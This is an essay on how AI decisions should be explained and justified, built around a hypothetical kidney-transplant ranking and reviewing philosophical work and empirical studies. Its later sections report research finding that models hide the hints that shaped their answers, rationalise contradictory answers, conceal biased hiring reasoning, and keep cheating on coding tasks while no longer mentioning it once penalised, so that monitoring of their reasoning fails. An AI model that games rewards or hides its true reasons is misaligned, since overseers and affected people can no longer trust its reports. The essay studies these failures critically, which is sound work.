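| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of what on the screen affected the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video worked reasonably well for all four goals. People shown the expected rewards were right about half the time when the agent was trying to lose a life, but close to chance for the other goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs. They could see how much reward each of the other agents expected, and when, but had trouble working out what the reward was for.

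This is some evidence against explaining an agent by its value alone, even when we divide that value over time. Towers and colleagues didn't test a version that divided it by source. People would probably have done much better with separate bars for dots and ghosts, since they could almost have read the answer from the labels.

People's ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned. They rated the description of the next action nearly as helpful as the video, although their answers with it were barely better than guesses. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although only the video led to more correct answers. Confidence could also be misleading, since people who felt very confident with the description of the next action were right only 20.8 per cent of the time.

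Some participants said they found the task or the explanations confusing, and four questions are too few to measure how well any one person understood an explanation. Even so, the study is a reason to be careful with the other ratings. People in Winikoff's study said they understood the drone, and people in Ehsan and colleagues' study ranked the talkative robot as the most understandable, but nobody checked whether they could predict what the drone or the robot would do next.

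## What a non-human decision-maker should have to give

Experiments can show which explanations people like or learn from, but not which ones they are owed. Some philosophers think we should explain a machine's decision by its reasons, as we would explain a person's. Others think a machine has no reasons, so we can only describe what caused its output. Still others think we should ask whether the decision was justified, not what led to it.

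We can test these views on a case adapted from *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026). A hospital uses a neural network trained on records of past transplants to rank 100 people who are waiting for a kidney. The network estimates how many years of life each person would gain. It ranks Tom 57th. It estimates that he has a 60 per cent chance of a successful transplant and would live 10 more years if it succeeds, so his expected gain is 6 years. The woman ranked first has an 80 per cent chance of success and would live 15 more years, so her expected gain is 12 years. A doctor has to approve the list before anyone gets a kidney.

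Suppose Tom's score is low mainly because he missed four appointments last year. In past records, people who missed appointments lost their new kidneys more often, perhaps because they also missed doses of the drugs that stop the body rejecting a transplant. But Tom missed his appointments because his bus route closed. If the hospital tells him only that the woman scored 12 and he scored 6, he won't know that the bus route matters.

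### Explaining a machine by its beliefs and goals

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that we should usually explain such a ranking the way we explain what people do. We could tell Tom that the network believed people who miss appointments tend to lose their transplants, and that its goal was to rank first those who would gain most. Like Dennett, Zerilli thinks we can talk this way if it helps us predict what the system will do, and he doesn't claim that networks literally have beliefs. In many cases, he thinks, an explanation of this kind that predicts the system's decisions well is all we need to judge whether a decision was justified.

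One of his arguments is that we ask no more of people. When a council bans tall buildings, we ask which considerations influenced most of the councillors, such as protecting a park, and we don't scan their brains. A human brain is at least as hard to understand as a neural network, so if a network takes over a person's job, we need some special reason to hold it to a higher standard.

Zerilli also defends these explanations on their own merits. They are short, whereas a list of everything the network calculated would hide the point Tom needs. We can also check them by prediction. If the missed appointments made the difference, Tom should move up the list when we delete them from his record. Prediction isn't enough, though, because an exact copy of the network would predict every ranking without explaining any of them.

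His best example is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies. Most of its training pictures of wolves had snow in the background, and an explanation program called LIME showed that the network was relying on the snow. The explanation "It believed that snow indicates a wolf" is short and lets anyone see that the classification was unjustified.

But an explanation can predict well and still name the wrong factor. Zerilli discusses a parole tool that uses age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. We might predict its scores accurately by citing race, even though race isn't one of its inputs. He accepts that this would be somewhat misleading but thinks it would still be valuable, as it would be to someone investigating discrimination. For Tom, the equivalent would be an explanation that cited how far he lives from the hospital. Distance might predict most patients'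 ranks, because people who live far away miss more appointments. But if Tom moved house, his rank wouldn't change. He needs a faithful explanation, one that identifies what produced his rank.

Zerilli makes an exception for correlations that nobody understands. One system found that people with asthma were more likely to recover from pneumonia. The reason turned out to be that doctors treated them more aggressively. If we couldn't find an explanation like that, we would know what the system "believed" but not how to interpret it.

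*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* objects to the comparison with people because people often regulate their later decisions by the reasons they give. A doctor who tells Tom that his missed appointments counted against him will feel some pressure to treat the next patient in the same way. A network is under no such pressure, and a separate program usually writes its explanations. Tom can still rely on the network to treat identical records identically, but he loses the extra care that Wasserman Rozen and colleagues expected from officials who have to give reasons.

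### What the doctor needs to know

The doctor who approves the list may need an explanation as much as Tom does. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that people who act on a machine's advice often can't be responsible for the decision unless they know the machine's reasons.

In Baum and colleagues' example, a manager called Herbert is filling a senior post. He puts an applicant called April, a Black woman, among his top three, but a hiring system leaves her out. It may have done so because people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or because it is biased against Black women. Herbert has good but inconclusive reasons for his own view, and he can't tell which explanation is right. If he follows the system, he may be discriminating against April without being able to know it. Baum and colleagues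 think he then isn't directly responsible for discriminating against her, although he did reject her.

Where the records clearly show whether Herbert or the system has been right more often, Baum and colleagues accept that he should trust the one with the better record. But it is hard to establish who is better at choosing managers, because nobody sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Even if disagreements are rare, there isn't much point in having advice that Herbert can use only when he already agrees with it.

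"Goals, Value Functions and Reasons" distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. Tom's doctor might think he missed one appointment when the system has a record of four, which she can settle by checking. Or they might have the same number but give it different weight, because she knows about the bus and the system treats every missed appointment as a sign that the patient won't take his drugs. She needs to know what the system counted and how much weight it gave it.

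A counterfactual explanation may not show why a fact affected the decision. Suppose Herbert learns that the system would have recommended April if her mother hadn't bribed Yale to admit her. He can't tell from this whether the system counted the bribe against April's character or only stopped counting her Yale degree in her favour. He might agree with one of these judgements and reject the other.

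This is a good argument for giving the doctor more than a score, but it is less clear that she needs the system's *reasons*. Baum and colleagues define a machine's motivating reason as information that plays a certain role in determining its output, and they say a machine can have such a reason without awareness. So if the doctor learns how much each missed appointment lowered Tom's score, she has roughly what they ask for. But someone who denied that the network had any reasons could give her the same information.

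### Causes without reasons

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects both Zerilli's view and that of Baum and colleagues. Graff divides theories of reason explanation into two families and argues that neither lets us attribute reasons to a black-box model.

On causal and dispositional theories, such as Davidson's, the agent's reason helps to bring the action about, and Tom's missed appointments did help to bring about his rank. But an agent's motivating reason is also something she takes to favour what she does. Graff finds it unclear how a network's causal states could amount to taking one thing to favour another. A cold room makes a thermostat switch on the heating, but few people would say that the thermostat takes the cold to favour heating. The network's response to missed appointments looks similar, since each one changes some numbers and Tom's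 score goes down.

Baum and colleagues could answer that "favouring" is just a matter of playing the right role, but they would then have to say which role. If every input that affects the output is a reason, "reason" means no more than "cause". We could ask for more. Suppose the network stopped penalising missed appointments when a patient's notes mentioned a closed bus route, and started again if the bus came back and he still didn't turn up. It would then be using the appointments as evidence about whether he would take his drugs, which is closer to what a doctor does. Tom's network can't do this because it has no information about buses.

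Interpretative theories hold that a reason explanation shows what was good about an action from the agent's point of view, as Dray's historian did for Louis XIV. Anyone who gives such an explanation should therefore be able to accurately answer further questions about why the agent cared. If we ask the doctor why missed appointments matter, she can say that a rejected kidney is wasted when it might have saved someone else. For the network, we can only say that missed appointments and rejection went together in the records. Graff adds that we have to assume the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs.

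Zerilli partly concedes this. He admits that the goal of a network that assigns risk scores is rather trivial and close to "doing what it does". Knowing that goal therefore tells us little about the network's reason for ranking Tom 57th, because the ranking served no wider goal.

Graff also worries that talk of reasons will create false expectations. A doctor who hears that the system "had its reasons" might assume it had taken things like closed bus routes into account, and rely on it too much. Graff recommends causal explanations instead.

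Even "causal" may be the wrong word. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that we should think of machine-learning systems as mathematical objects. Tom's score would then follow from his record and the network's settings the way 12 follows from 0.8 × 15. This distinction matters for theories of explanation but probably not for Tom, because on either view he learns that a different attendance record would have given him a different rank.

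### Agents that plan and speak

Graff's 2025 argument is about classifiers and the programs that explain them. It is harder to apply to an agent like the one that fetched coffee, which stored its goals and beliefs explicitly and consulted them to choose its actions. We can truthfully say that it went to the kitchen in order to get coffee. A causal theorist might accept that this goal produced the action, though Graff could still deny that the agent saw anything good about coffee.

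Language models are a harder case for the interpretative half. If we ask one why it ranked Tom low, why attendance matters and why a wasted kidney is bad, it can answer every question in terms we recognise. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom to argue that an AI system can be a rational agent if it can take part in giving and asking for reasons, however complex the network underneath.

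In *Decision-makers without Reasons*, a doctoral thesis from March 2026, Graff extends the denial to all current and foreseeable AI systems, at least for moral reasons. Graff draws on Wittgenstein to argue that these systems don't share our "form of life". According to Utrecht University's *PhD defence Joris Graff*, people can make moral choices because they belong to a community whose members learn from one another and hold one another responsible, and AI systems don't fully belong to it.

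This seems a good reason not to blame a language model as we would blame a doctor, but a weaker reason to deny that a particular fact could be the model's reason for a ranking. A newcomer who didn't share our moral practices could still put Tom low on a list because of his heart.

Schmidt, Baum and Speith defended the opposite view at a workshop in Utrecht the day before Graff's thesis defence. According to the programme (Utrecht University, *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, 2026), they hold that explaining an output by the system's practical reasons can sometimes faithfully describe what drives it, and is not just a convenient fiction. According to another summary of their paper (Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, *The Reasons of AI Systems*), their argument starts from the fact that we use these systems because they work so well for us. A system that works well in many different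 situations must be responding to something relevant in them, but Tom's network could work well on average while using missed appointments as a rough substitute for what matters.

It would help if we could look inside a system and identify its reasons. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) proposes a method based on a formal theory of reasons as a first step. It also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who wants researchers to describe AI systems by their goals and models of the world but says "we don't yet have any broad and reliable techniques" for doing so.

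### Justifying the ranking

Babic and colleagues think the hospital shouldn't wait for such techniques. In their view, Tom is entitled to a justification, so the hospital should show that good normative reasons support his place on the list, whatever happened inside the network. They suggest that a system is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms, and that we can trust such a system without understanding it as long as it is also reliable.

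The comparison of 12 years with 6 may not describe the network's reasons, but the hospital can still use it to argue that the woman should come first. That argument can't rest on expected value alone. Babic and colleagues say we may want to rule out race or religion as a factor whatever the consequences, and people have to decide this because a machine can't learn from data which moral principles to adopt.

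They give two arguments for separating trust from understanding. The first is London's point about medicines, which they apply to paracetamol. We trust it because of the trials and the institutions behind it. The second is that understanding can destroy trust. They imagine a simple organ-ranking program that is fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. Everyone can see how the program works, and that rule would stop anyone who looked from trusting it.

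Babic and colleagues are also sceptical about current explanations of black boxes. LIME, which found the snow behind the wolves, makes small changes to one person's data, records how the output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. They compare this sum to a straight line laid against a curve, where the line can fit at one point but not everywhere.

Suppose the network subtracts the square of the number of missed appointments, so that Tom, who missed four, loses 4² = 16 points. The curve's slope at four missed appointments is 8, so LIME would estimate that each one lowers his score by about 8 points. Tom would conclude that he would gain 4 × 8 = 32 points with perfect attendance, but he would gain only 16. For a patient who had missed one appointment, the estimate would be about 2 points, and neither patient would learn that the network squares the number.

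Another method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. It can give the wrong reason if it is applied to a quantity other than the one used to make the decision. tianpan.co's *The Explainability Trap* (2026) describes a credit model for which SHAP ranked past bankruptcies as the main reason for a refusal, although the number of credit inquiries had the largest effect on the score the bank used.

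### The appeal court and the bribed judge

Babic and colleagues compare their proposal to an appeal. In American federal courts, an appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them, then asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether her stated reasons are sound. The appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge sides with the police because she used to be a prosecutor, but that doesn't matter legally if her opinion holds up. Several good legal arguments may support the same ruling, and she may not know which considerations moved her.

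Babic and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from Tom's case. The trial judge had to write down her reasons, and the appeal judge reviews those. The network's output included no reasons, so the hospital has to supply them afterwards. The hospital will know a great deal about Tom, and if it looks long enough it can probably find something to support almost any rank.

In a footnote, they also make an exception for evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe, which would be relevant. They treat this as an extreme case, but I think it shows what is missing from the comparison. Even if the bribed judge's ruling was correct and her opinion flawless, the losing side could still complain, because she would have ruled the same way if the law had been on their side.

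A neural network can make the right decision for a reason as bad as a bribe. Suppose it ranks Tom 57th because of his postcode and ignores his serious heart condition, which would have justified the same rank. Judged by the reasons that favour it, his rank is fine. But the network will rank his neighbour just as low, even though his neighbour has a healthy heart.

Babic and colleagues can fairly reply that this network isn't reliable, so they never said we should trust it. But then we can't approve Tom's rank just by checking that good reasons support it. We have to know how the network would rank other people, and one of the best ways to find out is to learn which factors it responds to. In the sports car case, if one patient in 200 drives such a car, an audit of 1,000 rankings will include about five such patients, too few to reveal a small penalty. Someone who could see the list of factors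 would notice the penalty immediately.

Another of their examples supports the same conclusion. Suppose the first 50 places all go to White patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50, including Tom's, to Black patients in their twenties who are otherwise healthy. Expected years of life can't justify this order. The hospital might say instead that it drew lots. Babic and colleagues think a lottery might be fair for scarce vaccines in an emergency, though not normally for kidneys. But the hospital can use that defence only if it really drew lots, and nobody should believe that it did, because the probability that a fair draw would put all the White patients first is about 1 in 10²⁹.

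They also consider a clinic that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The rule may stand if the White patients really are sicker, but it may not if the clinic's tests tend to miss the illness in Black patients. So the clinic has to find out what caused the pattern before justifying it.

I think Babic and colleagues are right that the hospital owes Tom an argument for his place on the list, and that an explanation of the network isn't a substitute for one. But Tom can't point out that his bus route closed unless he knows that his attendance affected his rank. He needs a true account of what lowered his rank, as well as the hospital's argument for taking it into account.

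### Whether models' stated reasons are true

Suppose the hospital replaces the network with a language model, which reads each patient's notes, ranks the patients and writes a paragraph about each. It writes that Tom is 57th because of his heart. This explanation could be wrong, even though it seems to give Tom everything he could ask for. People often give plausible but mistaken reasons for their own choices, and researchers have found that models do too.

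In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. If a model switched to the suggested answer with the hint, they inferred that it had used the hint and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

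They also trained a model in six settings where it could earn rewards by choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. It learned to do this almost every time. In five of the six settings, it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

These rates depend on the kind of hint. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a similar test in August 2025 with hints that a model could use only by working something out. The models' reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the hints. So written reasoning seems to be a better guide when a model needs it to reach the answer. This doesn't help Tom much, since his postcode could influence a model without the model having to work anything out.

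Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for contradictions instead. They asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then asked the question the other way round. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers counted how often a model's answers to a pair of questions showed this kind of rationalisation:

| Model | Pairs of questions |
| --- | --- |
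| GPT-4o mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with written reasoning | 0.04% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself here, yet it did not mention three quarters of the hints in Chen and colleagues' test. A model can therefore be very consistent and still leave out what influenced it.

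The closest test to Tom's case involved job applications. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that when they gave models realistic details about a company and told them to be selective, the share of applicants offered interviews differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. The models favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. They could infer race even from the name of a college, and their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

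In 2026, Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for such effects. Their program suggests features that might matter, edits applications to add or remove each one, and flags any feature that changes the decisions but doesn't appear among the model's stated reasons. They tried it on six models that made hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. It found the known effects of race and gender, and some that nobody had been looking for, such as the effects of writing formally or speaking Spanish.

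A model's explanation of its action may leave out an influence because the model has no access to it. Anthropic tested this by inserting known concepts into the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.1 and asking whether it noticed anything. tianpan.co reports that the model correctly identified its own state only about 20 per cent of the time. In another study, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

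Training can also make a model's stated reasons less reliable. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that they could often catch a model cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning, where it sometimes wrote openly about its plans to cheat. When they penalised it for writing about these plans, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Zerilli's assumption that machine-learning systems are too simple to deceive us was reasonable for the networks he had in mind, but we can't assume this about these newer models. If the hospital rewarded its model for giving reasons that patients accepted, patients might accept more of its reasons even though the reasons were no truer.

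Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have different rates. The method is more useful than the figures. To check what the model wrote about Tom, the hospital could delete the heart condition from his notes and run the ranking again several times. If he stays near 57th, his heart condition didn't put him there. The hospital could then restore the heart condition and delete the missed appointments.

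The hospital could also ask whether the model's reasons bind it. In Brandom's account, someone who gives a reason takes on a commitment, and has to repair or withdraw it if it conflicts with something else they say. Muhammad's *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* applies this standard to one short answer from Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. A single answer is little evidence about models in general, but the standard is a good one. If the model says that Tom's heart condition put him 57th, it should treat the same condition the same way in the next patient, or point to a difference. A model that ranks each patient in a separate conversation has no record of what it told Tom, so the hospital would have to check for consistency itself.

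### Published values

Some developers publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude, among other things, to be honest and to put safety and ethics ahead of being helpful.

Such documents are useful in the way Babic and colleagues have in mind. Suppose a surgeon asks Claude to exaggerate a friend's symptoms to move the friend up the list, and Claude agrees. We can say Claude failed by its developer's standard without knowing why it agreed. Tom could use the document in a complaint, much as he could use a doctor's professional code.

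Jifan Zhang and colleagues used published rules in this way in 2025. They wrote more than 300,000 requests in which a model had to favour one value over another, and gave them to twelve models. The models disagreed sharply on more than 70,000. OpenAI's models were far more likely to break OpenAI's own rules on the requests that divided the twelve models most. But the models that judged the answers often disagreed about whether an answer broke the rules, so the rules don't settle every case.

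A developer's published rules are much weaker evidence of why a model did something than of what the developer was aiming for. Anthropic's constitution says that training is imperfect and that Claude may not fit the description in every respect. A model may also cite a rule only because it has learned to cite it. OpenAI has trained some of its models to recall its safety rules and reason from them before they answer. This may well make the rules more likely to guide the answer, but we would expect the model to mention them whether or not they did.

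Following a rule isn't proof either, as Velleman's two shopkeepers show. If a model tells Tom that his chance of a successful transplant is only 60 per cent, it may be following a rule about honesty, or just repeating a figure from his notes. We could find out more by adding an instruction from the hospital to keep patients optimistic. If the model still gives Tom the figure, and does the same in many similar cases, it is more plausible that something like honesty explains its answer.

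The hospital could publish its own rule, for example that missed appointments count against a patient only if he had no good excuse. Tom could then appeal, using an old bus timetable as evidence, and he might win even if nobody discovered what caused the model's decision. But the hospital would still have to discover the cause before it could promise his neighbour a fair place on the next list.
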